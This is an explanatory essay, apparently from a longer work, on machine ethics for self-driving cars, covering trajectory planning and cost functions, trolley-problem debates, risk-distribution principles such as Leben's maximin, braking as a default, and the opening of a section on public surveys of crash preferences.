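# Machine Ethics and the Self-Driving Car: How Algorithms Should Decide When Lives Are at Risk

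## How a self-driving car decides, and what machine ethics asks

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act in morally acceptable ways. It is distinct from the ethics of people who use machines, so it covers the speed a driverless car selects for itself but not whether a human driver may speed. The self-driving car is the field's most developed case. Its software plans a path many times a second around people who can get hurt, and no human can check each choice.

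Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a lorry approaches from the other direction. There is room to pass, but not much. Each extra half metre the car gives the cyclist brings it half a metre closer to the lorry. The cyclist would suffer nearly all of the injury if the car clipped the bicycle, while the people in the car would suffer nearly all of it if the car hit the much heavier lorry. The car can also stay behind the cyclist and delay its passengers. Such encounters almost never injure anyone, but a fleet of cars repeats the manoeuvre many thousands of times, so passing cyclists a little closer would eventually injure more of them.

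Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) discuss a similar case in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, in which a car drives between a cyclist and a truck. They use it to argue that lowering the risk to a car's occupants generally raises it for vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body around them. Engineers had encountered the problem by 2014. A Google patent from that year, *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, covers a method that begins by classifying a nearby vehicle as a motorcycle, a car or a truck.

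More careful driving does not solve the problem. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that at 100 km/h a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded articulated lorry about eight. Nobody can reliably predict what everyone nearby will do in that time, so some risk always remains, and somebody bears it. Human drivers also share out this risk, mostly without noticing, such as when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist room. When software does this, it follows rules that somebody wrote or training data that somebody picked beforehand.

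### From sensors to steering

Engineers usually divide driving software into four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, such as cyclists and lorries, with their positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects what the car will do, and control converts that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Some developers train one neural network to cover several stages at once, though the jobs remain the same.

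Each stage passes its uncertainty on to the next. Sensors have noise, limited range and blind areas, such as the space behind a parked van. Perception software can mistake one kind of object for another. Even when it correctly labels a pedestrian, the software has to estimate whether she is about to step into the road. The planner therefore works with probabilities. For example, a path close to a blind area carries a slightly higher chance of collision because someone may come out of it.

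A trajectory is a planned path with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. A trajectory planner is software that generates or evaluates possible trajectories and selects one to drive. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe a research planner from the Technical University of Munich that first generates many candidate trajectories. For the car behind the cyclist, one candidate would hang back, another would pass with a metre to spare, and a third with a metre and a half. A neural network forecasts the most likely path of every other road user, with a spread of probability around it. The program uses these forecasts to estimate the risk to every road user under each candidate. It then sorts the candidates by whether they meet its basic requirements, scores those in the best available group,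 and selects the one with the lowest score. It repeats this process at each time step.

The cost function is the formula that scores each trajectory by adding up penalties for things the designers want less of. In the Munich planner, these penalties fall under safety, mobility (getting there quickly) and comfort, which the program measures by acceleration and how abruptly the acceleration changes. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet. The planner may never break a hard constraint, but it may break a soft one and take a penalty. Goodall shows why the choice between hard and soft matters with an example from the philosopher Patrick Lin, in which a fallen branch blocks the lane on a road with a double yellow line. With no oncoming traffic, a reasonable person drives around the branch. A car with a hard constraint against crossing the line waits until someone clears the branch.

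A driving system does all of this within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for. A company that keeps its cars off narrow country roads avoids the case of the cyclist and the lorry by leaving that manoeuvre to human drivers.

### Where a moral judgement can enter

Several parts of this chain involve moral choices, though none is labelled "ethics". One is the harm model, which estimates how badly a collision would injure each person. Geisslinger and his co-authors fitted theirs to American crash records, using the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle between them and the area of impact. They fitted people inside vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender, and declined to say whether death is worse than an injury that limits a person for life. A different team could have decided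 otherwise, and the same car with a model that included age would steer differently past a schoolchild than past a pensioner.

A car's assessment of risk also depends on whose view of the danger it includes. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of a car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in ahead of it. The manoeuvre may be objectively safe, but the people in the slower vehicle may still feel endangered. According to the paper, existing planning research leaves out this second perspective. A cyclist might also feel endangered by a car that passes smoothly but only eighty centimetres away.

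Ethics also enters through the weights in the cost function. A higher weight on mobility makes the car overtake sooner and accept a narrower gap, while a higher weight on risk may keep it behind the bicycle for a kilometre. Designers cannot derive the right ratio from physics. In an emergency, when no acceptable trajectory is left, the Munich planner drops mobility and comfort and counts only risk. This is a moral choice, even though most people would probably agree with it.

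Constraints can also carry moral content. Geisslinger and colleagues set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and staying behind would not, the car stays behind, however much time it loses. An approach from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, uses the legal idea of a duty of care and forbids any action that violates the car's duty to other people. If a cyclist swerves into its path, the car must deal with the conflict between itself and the cyclist, and may not leave its lane and hit a third party who was obeying the law. The planner never compares the likely injuries of the cyclist and the third party, because the constraint already rules out that manoeuvre.

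Training data is the least visible of these places. A network that learns to drive by imitating people will pass cyclists at roughly the distance people do, whether or not that distance is good. In their 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues cite Amitai and Oren Etzioni for the point that watching people teaches a car what is common, which may not be ethical.

### Four kinds of ethical agent

The term "machine ethics" goes back to 1987, when Mitchell Waldrop used it in *AI Magazine*, but most work on building ethical machines came later. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched for work that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it, and found 49 papers on 48 machines. Researchers give two main reasons for trying to build them. Machines with more freedom of action can do more damage, so they need some moral standard, and trying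 to program an ethical theory shows where it is vague. Some authors hold that a machine should not act on its own where people disagree about the right act. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that declining to act is also a moral choice, and that keeping automated cars off the road means allowing any accidents they would have prevented.

How much ethics does a machine need to contain before it counts as an ethical machine? The usual reference point is a scheme by the philosopher James Moor, which he sets out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

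- Ethical impact agents have effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design. A cash machine pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information across a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict.
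- Full ethical agents do this too, and also have consciousness, intentions and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Every car is an ethical impact agent. A driverless car is also at least an implicit ethical agent, like the airliner autopilot that Tolmeijer and colleagues use as an example, because its engineers designed it to brake for people and keep its distance, even if its code never mentions morality. The Munich planner comes closer to being an explicit agent. Its cost function contains moral principles by name, and Tolmeijer and colleagues count a machine as explicit when its normative premises are directly in its programming or reasoning. Under Moor's stricter description, an explicit agent must also resolve conflicts between principles, which a fixed set of weights does only in a rather thin sense. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents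 may sometimes be one of degree, so the planner seems best placed between the two, and like every other car it is not a full ethical agent.

Moor thought that builders should aim for explicit agency, since full agency is too high a target and implicit agency too low. Some object that a machine without consciousness cannot do ethics at all. Moor replied that a chess program has no consciousness either, yet it plays good chess because it gets the right information and processes it well. Ethics, unlike chess, has no agreed test for success, which weakens the comparison. Moor's partial answer is to ask the machine to justify its decisions and then judge the justifications. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent, and one can reasonably doubt that an autopilot is an agent at all. Czyszczoń (2025) has since asked whether the four categories still capture what matters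 for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

### Writing the ethics in, or letting the machine learn it

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in their influential 2009 book *Moral Machines*, distinguish two basic ways to make a machine behave ethically. In top-down design, people build a decision procedure from a moral theory or a set of rules. In bottom-up design, the machine learns or evolves its own way of telling right from wrong, without explicit guidance from any one theory. A hybrid design combines the two. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a system that begins with some rules or values and then modifies them.

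One top-down system holds a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" above "do not damage property". Other components identify which principles each possible action would violate, and the system selects the least unethical action according to the ranking. A bottom-up system by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson learns from pairs of actions in past dilemmas, with one action in each pair more ethical than the other. Each action has scores for features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, and the program extracts a general rule from the pairs. Another uses reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a reward for the correct choice and a penalty for the wrong one.

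For the cyclist, a top-down designer writes a rule that sets a minimum passing distance. A bottom-up designer trains the planner on recordings of good drivers, and a hybrid designer might train it the same way but still enforce the minimum distance. Engineers can check a written rule before the car goes on the road and predict what the car will do, but someone has to turn a phrase like "leave enough room" into a number, and the phrase can lose much of its meaning in the process. A trained planner avoids that step, but it may learn the wrong thing from the recordings or fail in a situation unlike anything in its data, and its decisions are harder to explain afterwards.

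### The moral theories and the original trolley cases

Top-down design starts from an ethical theory, and three matter most for cars. Consequentialism judges an act by its results. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, says the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so the car should pass at whatever distance gives the lowest total expected injury to everyone involved. Engineers like this approach because a car's planning software already optimises. The difficulty is who gets hurt. Goodall describes a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider is likely to do less damage, so a utilitarian car would hit the person who took precautions.

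Deontology judges an act by whether it respects duties and rights. Immanuel Kant, its central figure, held that people should act only on principles they could will as universal law and should never treat a person merely as a means. Computers apply rules of this type literally, which makes them harder to program than they look. Goodall imagines a car that follows Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human being. Such a car might fail to brake before a crash, because braking would first give its passengers whiplash.

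Contractualists look for principles that people would agree to as members of a fair social contract, as in John Rawls's work, or that nobody could reasonably reject, in T. M. Scanlon's version. They would want a passing rule that the cyclist, the car's passengers and the lorry driver could all accept. Virtue ethicists judge an agent's character. Fewer builders have taken up this approach, since it is hard to say what a machine's character would be.

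Working designs tend to mix these theories. A planner can combine hard limits, which are deontological, with a cost function, which is consequentialist. Goodall, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, cites radiation protection as a precedent. There, any exposure must be justified, the people in charge must optimise the total exposure, and no individual may receive more than a set dose.

The most famous test cases for these theories come from a debate about abortion, and philosophers disagree about how well they fit self-driving cars. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the track the driver picks. She also imagined a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing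 and executing an innocent man. In both cases, killing one person would save five, so Foot asked why the driver should steer towards the one workman when the judge may not execute the innocent man.

According to the doctrine of double effect, the cases differ because the driver merely foresees a death, while the judge intends one. Foot came to prefer another explanation, which is that people have negative duties to refrain from injuring others and positive duties to help them, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring someone in order to help others. Foot also remarked that in real life the man on the track would hardly ever be certain to die, because he might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel.

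Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, found a case that this explanation does not cover. The driver has fainted, and a bystander can throw a switch that turns the trolley away from five people and towards one. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five die but kills nobody. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone, yet Thomson judged that he may throw it. But a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. This leaves the harder puzzle of why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not.

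One natural Kantian reply is that the surgeon uses his victim and the bystander does not, since the bystander could save the five just as well if the one man were absent. Thomson tested this reply with a case in which the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley would still reach the five if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the man to be there. Thomson thought the bystander may still turn the trolley, because a bit of extra track can hardly make a major moral difference, and she concluded that the reply was too simple.

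## Philosophical arguments about crashes and risk

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) argued that engineers need a strategy for crashing as well as one for avoiding crashes, because a car that is about to crash usually has more options than a runaway trolley or an aircraft. A trolley can only follow its rails, and almost any collision between aircraft is a catastrophe, but a car can often brake, steer or do both to change what it hits or how hard. Goodall's case rests on three claims: automated cars will almost certainly crash, some of their decisions before a crash will be moral ones, and there is no obvious way to put human morals into software.

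### Why a car needs a plan for crashing

Goodall argues that crashes will continue even if cars have perfect sensors and no faults. Such a car can still end up in what roboticists call an inevitable collision state, a position and speed from which every possible movement ends in a collision. He gives the example of a car waiting at a red light, with other vehicles on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The car detects the truck but can't escape because the other vehicles block its way.

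Handing control back to a human does not help much. Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, cites simulator experiments suggesting that people who have been reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to grasp the situation again, while a typical accident allows only one or two.

An automated car may be able to choose between different crashes. Goodall adapts an example from Gary Marcus in which the car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can steer off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving one vehicle. It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving two. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which will end in a severe off-centre collision unless the bus returns to its own lane. Nobody gets hurt if the bus does return, but that is unlikely. A simple program would multiply the severity of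 each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each path, and take the path with the lowest total. Goodall considers the probabilities harder to work out technically, but thinks the severities raise the harder moral problem because somebody has to put death, injury and damaged property on a single scale. That person makes these judgements months or years before the crash.

Leaving crashes out of a car's program would not avoid the choice of how it should crash. Hübner and White (2018) point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that a car without an explicit crash rule will still crash in some way, determined by its ordinary driving controls.

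In his companion chapter, Goodall answers nine objections to this research. One is that a car only needs to avoid being legally at fault. He replies that it should also protect the people who caused the danger. The objection he calls perhaps the strongest is that, if driverless cars save lives, any research that delays them leads to the deaths of people whom an earlier launch would have saved.

Goodall replies that total deaths can fall while one group does worse, and that the public might well reject a technology that saved drivers but killed more cyclists. People also do not judge dangers by totals alone (they fear a nuclear meltdown far more than traffic), so a car that behaves unacceptably could lose the public trust that its benefits depend on. Finally, the safety advantage was still speculative in 2014. By his figures, an automated car would have had to travel 482 million kilometres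 without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it had a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. This last reply is the most dated, because driverless fleets now have a road record to examine. The objection, however, is mainly about timing. It gives a reason to launch before the ethics is finished, but makers must still decide what a car launched early will do on the bridge, and they can make that decision carefully.

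### Choosing whom to hit

Lin begins with a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an eighty-year-old woman unless it swerves into one of them. Many people would spare the girl because she has more of her life ahead of her. However, the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, commits its members not to discriminate by age, and Lin thinks choosing victims by age seems wrong in the same way as choosing them by race. A random choice would treat the two alike, but it would also decide who dies without any deliberation.

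Lin then considers cars designed to make crashes less harmful. A car designed to protect its own occupants should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle, while one designed to protect everyone else should hit a heavy vehicle with a good safety record, such as a Volvo SUV. Either way, the manufacturer has chosen in advance which class of road users will be hit, and Lin argues that this closely resembles a targeting algorithm. The Volvo's owner has done nothing wrong and would be hit because they bought a safe car. The policy could also backfire, because drivers who know about it have a reason to buy less safe cars and motorcyclists have a reason to ride without helmets. One could reply that a rider without a helmet is reckless and ought to be the one who gets hit. Lin answers that this reply goes beyond minimising harm and makes a judgement about justice, which is what he wanted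 to show.

The comparison with weapons is loose, because a soldier who selects a target wants to hit it, while a car's designers would rather it hit nobody. Both cases still involve systematic selection. In a car, a harm model that includes vehicle mass and a cost function that minimises harm are enough to produce it, even without code written for particular makes such as Volvo.

Lin also holds designers to a higher standard than drivers. In one of his cases, a self-driving car has stopped at a junction to let children cross when it detects a pickup truck about to hit it from behind. The collision would give the car's passenger whiplash at worst. The car turns right to get out of the way, as it was programmed to do, and this clears a path for the truck, which kills two of the children. A human driver might do the same in a panic, and few people would call it murder. But the programmer was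 not acting in an emergency. A court might treat the deaths as premeditated homicide if she foresaw the case, or as gross negligence if she did not.

Another of Lin's cases concerns consent. A car on a cliff road meets a school bus partly in its lane, and a collision would put 30 people at risk, including the car's only passenger. If each has a one-in-three chance of dying, the collision would cause ten expected deaths, compared with one if the car drives off the cliff. A car that minimises expected deaths would therefore kill its passenger. She might have chosen to sacrifice herself, but Lin objects to a machine making that choice for her when she never knew it could.

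### How far the trolley comparison holds

Philosophers still disagree about whether it helps to compare cases like these to the trolley problem. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, divides the disagreement into three disputes. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, defines a trolley case as one in which a collision is imminent and unavoidable, the agent can still choose who is harmed, and the outcome of every action is certain.

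Trolley cases assume that outcomes are certain, which is the easiest of their conditions to attack. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a self-driving car carrying five passengers. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for them, and the car can save the five only by swerving onto the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. This resembles a trolley case, but in practice the outcomes would be uncertain. The car may recognise the model of truck but cannot know its load. The truck driver may brake half a second before impact. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump aside. Many people who think it wrong to hit him if he is certain to die might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five. Trolley cases leave out such judgements about risk.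 Nyholm and Smids draw on Hansson's complaint that moral theory generally assumes known outcomes, although outcomes are rarely known in real decisions about human lives.

Nyholm and Smids also point out that one person at a switch has seconds to act and is allowed to consider only a few facts, while engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and citizens have to agree on a crash program well in advance and can consider anything they think relevant. Nyholm and Smids accept that this difference in timing could change which principle is right. Minimising expected deaths may be a sound policy for people planning ahead, even if it is a poor standard for judging what a frightened driver did.

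The trolley stories also leave out questions of responsibility, such as who let the trolley run away and whether the bystander will go to prison. The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm and Smids quote, points out that railways normally keep bystanders away from the switches and that the law forbids them to touch the equipment. He concludes that trolley cases are useless for real ethics. Nyholm and Smids think this goes too far, since unrealistic examples can be useful for theory. But they insist that planning for real crashes requires asking what the people who sell, use and permit these cars are responsible for.

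*Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a critic must not only list these differences but show that they prevent us from drawing reasonable conclusions about cars from our judgements about trolleys. Lin makes a similar point with an analogy. Researchers have sent spiders into orbit to learn how weightlessness affects their webs, and the fact that spiders do not live in space is no objection to the experiment. The philosopher Geoff Keeling has also defended idealised cases against the charge that they are irrelevant to automated vehicles. If the number of people at risk matters when their deaths are certain, it presumably still matters when their deaths are only likely.

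This defence works up to a point, because idealised cases can show which considerations count but not how much each should count as probabilities change. Someone who is sure that the car may not kill the pedestrian to save five people still has to decide whether it may take a 10% or 1% chance of killing the pedestrian to save them.

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues have raised a practical objection, arguing that such dilemmas are too rare, and too hard for a car to detect, to guide engineering. Himmelreich rejects the argument from rarity because even rare situations will occur over enough driving, and the car's program will produce some response when they do. Detection is a bigger obstacle. A car that cannot tell that it is in a dilemma cannot apply a special rule for dilemmas. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also reports that current systems cannot reliably detect a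 person's age, gender or social status, or always determine how many people are present. These limits are a serious problem for rules that refer to such facts, but much less of a problem for a cost function, which runs all the time and does not have to recognise a dilemma first.

Himmelreich offers what he considers a better version of the practical objection. A trolley case needs a crash that the car cannot avoid and a car that can still choose, but on real roads these conditions tend to exclude each other. If the crash follows a total system failure, the car has no control and so cannot choose. If the car is working and moving slowly, it has time to choose, but hitting a wall would only injure its passenger while hitting a pedestrian might kill the pedestrian, so the harms are no longer equal. If it is moving fast enough for the wall to kill the passenger, it probably cannot steer well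 enough to have a real choice. He presents this as a worry rather than a proof, because it depends on engineering facts that he does not try to settle. Unequal harms also do not make a choice easy. Whether a slow car should break its passenger's leg or risk a pedestrian's life is still a moral question.

Himmelreich proposes looking at mundane situations, such as pedestrian crossings and left turns at junctions. These matter because a company's cars repeat them constantly, and because software needs a specific answer where a human driver can improvise. For example, approaching a crossing very slowly is safest when somebody might step out, but it holds up everyone behind. Himmelreich thinks such trade-offs need a political answer, meaning a rule that people can accept while still disagreeing about morality, whereas in trolley cases each person gives a private moral verdict. In a popular essay,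 he also calls extreme situations a distraction. That seems too strong, because a city that settles how its cars should approach crossings still has to decide what they do when somebody steps out too late.

### Leben's algorithm and Keeling's objection

In 2017, Derek Leben proposed a rule for these cases based on Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing which position in society they will hold. As Geisslinger and colleagues summarise the algorithm, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action. It then selects the action everyone would agree to if nobody knew whether they would be the passenger, the pedestrian or the driver in the next lane. Leben argues that self-interested people in this position would follow the maximin principle and make the worst position as good as possible. The car therefore takes the action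 whose lowest chance of survival is highest. For example, if the lowest chance is the pedestrian's 20% when the car goes straight on and the passenger's 60% when it swerves, the car swerves.

In a 2018 reply, Keeling argued that cars should not use Leben's algorithm. One problem is that it considers only survival, so it misses injuries that people live through. A more basic problem is that it gives too much weight to whoever is worst off. If going straight would leave one person with a 1% chance of survival and twenty others perfectly safe, while swerving would give all twenty-one a 2% chance, then under Leben's rule the car should swerve. Nearly everyone would die so that one person's chance of survival could rise by one percentage point.

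The example also casts doubt on the step from the veil of ignorance to the maximin principle. A person with an equal chance of being any of the twenty-one would survive about 95% of the time if the car went straight on and 2% of the time if it swerved, so almost anyone acting from self-interest would choose to have it go straight. The economist John Harsanyi raised this type of objection against Rawls in the 1970s. Rawls had reasons for telling people behind the veil to ignore probabilities, but he was designing the basic institutions of a society, and those reasons apply poorly to a car whose software already estimates the probabilities.

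### From dilemmas to the ethics of risk

By 2016 Goodall was recommending that engineers treat crash decisions as risk management, and others have since developed the idea using the ethics of risk, which asks when people may expose others to possible harm and how that exposure should be shared. Hansson, one of the field's main figures, distinguishes three roles in any decision about risk: the person exposed, the person who benefits and the person who decides. A single figure for total risk does not show who fills these roles. When a car passes a cyclist, for example, the cyclist is exposed, the passenger saves time and a software team has made the decision.

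Geisslinger and colleagues (2021) compare the ethics of risk with traditional ethical theories as a basis for software. Fixed rules do not account for probabilities, and engineers would need one for every unusual case. Utilitarian optimisation permits sacrificing one person to benefit others, and a machine that learns virtue is hard to explain. The ethics of risk accounts for probabilities and applies at every moment of a drive, so the car does not need to detect whether it is in an emergency. Investigators can also review the car's calculations after a crash.

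The theory must still specify how a car should distribute risk. Geisslinger and his co-authors consider three principles, each of which fails in at least one case.

Under the Bayes principle, the car minimises total risk, regardless of who bears it. If one path puts a risk of 0.05 on a single cyclist and another puts 0.01 on each of six people, the car takes the first, because 0.05 is less than 0.06. If cars make this choice every day on the same road, cyclists repeatedly bear more risk so that everybody else is safer.

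Under the equality principle, the car minimises the differences between people's risks, regardless of how large those risks are. Geisslinger and colleagues imagine a choice between a path on which two people certainly die and a path on which one person has a 1% chance of a trivial injury and the other is safe. A car following the equality principle would take the first path, because both people face the same risk.

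Geisslinger and colleagues consider a different version of the maximin principle from Leben's. It compares the worst harm anyone could suffer on each path and ignores how likely that harm is. In their example, one path has a 1% chance of killing one person and endangers nobody else. On the other path, that person and a group of others are each certain to suffer harm of 0.99, on a scale where death is 1. The principle selects the second path, however large the group is. The example does not apply to Leben's algorithm, which uses probabilities, but both versions share the fault of letting one person's position outweigh everyone else's.

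They propose adding the three principles together, each with its own weight. They borrow the approach from Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, who found that no single principle was enough for allocating scarce medical treatment. With sensible weights, the combination prevents the worst results, such as a car choosing two certain deaths over a scratch.

The combination leaves out who created the danger, which the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues matters a great deal. He holds that people who voluntarily do something that foreseeably puts others at risk, when they have reasonable alternatives, become liable to bear more of the risk when things go wrong. Choosing to travel in a self-driving car will usually create some liability, so he concludes that, other things being equal, the car should shift risk from bystanders to its own users. Lin makes a similar suggestion, on the grounds that the occupants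 brought the car onto the road.

Kauppinen's principle fits a common intuition, but it is hard to apply. The passenger may be a child who did not choose the trip, or a disabled person with no other way to get to work. A pedestrian who creates danger by crossing against a red light may be four years old. Geisslinger and colleagues agree that it would be reasonable to assign more risk to a pedestrian who crosses on red, but in 2021 they had no way to measure individual responsibility. They suggested a rougher method that would favour pedestrians as a group, including careless ones, because their low weight and speed bring less danger into traffic.

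### Whether the weights hide the dilemma

Geisslinger and colleagues tested whether thinking about risk removes the trolley problem by applying their formula to the classic case. Five people are on one path, one is on the other, and anyone the car hits is certain to die. Total risk is five on the first path and one on the second, so the Bayes principle favours hitting the one person. The worst harm is the same on both, so the maximin principle favours neither path. By their count, the differences in risk add up to five on both paths, so the equality principle favours neither path either. Any weight above zero on the Bayes principle therefore makes the car kill the one person, which they note agrees with human intuition.

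They then change one number, setting the harm to each of the five at 0.2 because the collision would only injure them. Total risk is now 1 on both paths, so the Bayes principle favours neither, while the equality and maximin principles both favour hitting the five. This may be the right result, since five moderate injuries seem better than a death. But it depends on someone having assigned such an injury a harm of 0.2. At 0.3, the Bayes principle would favour killing the one, and the car's choice would depend on the weights given to the three principles.

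The tie under the equality principle depends on whom the calculation includes. Geisslinger and colleagues get five on both paths by leaving out the people in the car. With one unharmed passenger included, the differences add up to ten if the car hits the five and six if it hits the one, so the equality principle favours hitting the one, as the Bayes principle does. Other choices about whom to count matter just as much. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* proposes a planner that can switch between minimising risk from its own perspective and from that of any other road user, but somebody must still decide whose perspective it should take, and when.

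Scholars disagree about who should set the weights. Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue from game theory that one mandatory setting would serve everyone best. Giuseppe Contissa and colleagues prefer an "ethical knob" that lets each user pick a point between altruist and egoist, with higher insurance premiums for the egoists. Nyholm and Smids oppose personal settings because coordination would be harder among cars with different crash programs. Another problem with the knob is that pedestrians, who may bear the risk, have no say in a setting chosen by the people in the car, who benefit from the trip.

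Treating crashes as a matter of risk makes the dilemma rarer but does not eliminate it. Once the car considers every path and the real probabilities, many situations that look like a choice between two deaths turn out to include an option that spreads a small risk tolerably well. Where no such option exists, the car's choice depends on the weights, and setting them means answering the original moral question with numbers. Regulators can read these weights and critics can dispute them, which is not possible with a driver's reflexes. The main danger is that a table of weights looks like an engineering matter, so the people who ought to argue about it may never hear of it.

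### Public decisions or a default of braking

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, want that argument to take place in public. They hold that regulators must decide in advance what cars do in dilemmas, and that ordinary people's views should help determine the answer. They write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Much of the short book is a dialogue between two fictional professors, Principia, who trusts legal and moral principle, and Skeptico, who thinks survey evidence should be considered.

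Paulo and Kirchmair follow Julian Savulescu and colleagues in judging a policy by how well it fits both considered public preferences and the main moral theories, rather than proposing to turn majority opinion directly into law. They add human rights as a tie-breaker. For example, utilitarians would generally say a car should spare the young because they have more years to live, while Kantians would forbid any such distinction, and the public is divided. Paulo and Kirchmair therefore use the human right to equal treatment to break the tie in favour of ignoring age. They find a clearer answer when the groups at risk differ in size, and they consider the widespread preference for saving the larger group perhaps the most important finding of the book.

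Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg, accepts much of this but rejects the practical conclusion. He adds a third character, an engineer called Technico. One of his criticisms concerns a survey that Paulo and Kirchmair cite. They say 81.6% of people in it still wanted to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. Hölzer reads the survey's supplementary data as showing the reverse, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If he is right, Paulo and Kirchmair lose one piece of evidence for their main finding.

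Hölzer also finds a gap in Paulo and Kirchmair's philosophical argument. They think that a car may swerve to save a larger group, but deny that a controller may steer a small occupied car into the path of a runaway vehicle to save five pedestrians, which would use its passenger as a barrier. They admit that no explanation of this difference has convinced many philosophers. Hölzer suggests giving up the view that redirecting is permissible, and notes that Thomson did so more than twenty years after judging that the bystander may turn the trolley. He also objects to their treatment of probability. They set it aside when they defend trolley cases, saying that the moral issue is not about the chances, but then tell regulators that probabilities matter.

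Hölzer proposes that a car facing a crash should brake, and that swerving should need special justification. Swerving requires knowing that the new path is better, and the car usually lacks that information. Other drivers may react unpredictably, and the car may have failed to detect somebody in the next lane. Leaving the road adds the risks of loose surfaces, obstacles and rolling over. Braking reduces the energy of the crash without involving anyone new. It also protects people who were obeying the law, since he expects most real dilemmas to begin with somebody breaking it. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping already allows evasive manoeuvres only under strict conditions.

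Davnall (2019) anticipated this idea in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, using vehicle dynamics to argue that a car in such a case does best to brake as effectively as it can. Tyres have limited grip, and a car that uses some of it to steer has less left for braking. But Geisslinger and colleagues point out that this reasoning weakens when the obstacles are at different distances, because the car may then have more room to slow down on another path. Lin adds that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a tailgater close behind. Goodall notes that at highway speeds, braking and swerving together is often more effective than braking alone. In Nyholm and Smids's case, the five passengers gain only a little from braking, because the truck is still moving towards them.

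These examples do not refute Hölzer, who defends braking as a default rather than an absolute ban on swerving. He holds that braking is appropriate until cars can manage the uncertainties of evasive action, so his rule should allow more swerving as prediction improves. It is probably the best available rule for a car that cannot tell whether swerving would help. But it leaves the risk with whoever is already in the car's path, which is easy to defend when that person ran a red light and much harder when the car misjudged a gap. It also applies only once a crash is imminent. A car about to overtake a cyclist as a lorry approaches has to choose its distance from each before there is any reason to brake.

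## Surveys of what people want the car to do

Paulo and Kirchmair want public opinion to help decide what a car does in a crash dilemma, where it cannot avoid injuring someone but can affect who is injured. Survey researchers have found that people's answers are fairly stable on some points, such as saving more lives rather than fewer. On others, especially age, the answers vary considerably with how researchers ask the question.

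### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. The researchers recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The participants also rated how cars should behave on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. The second survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from one to a hundred. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

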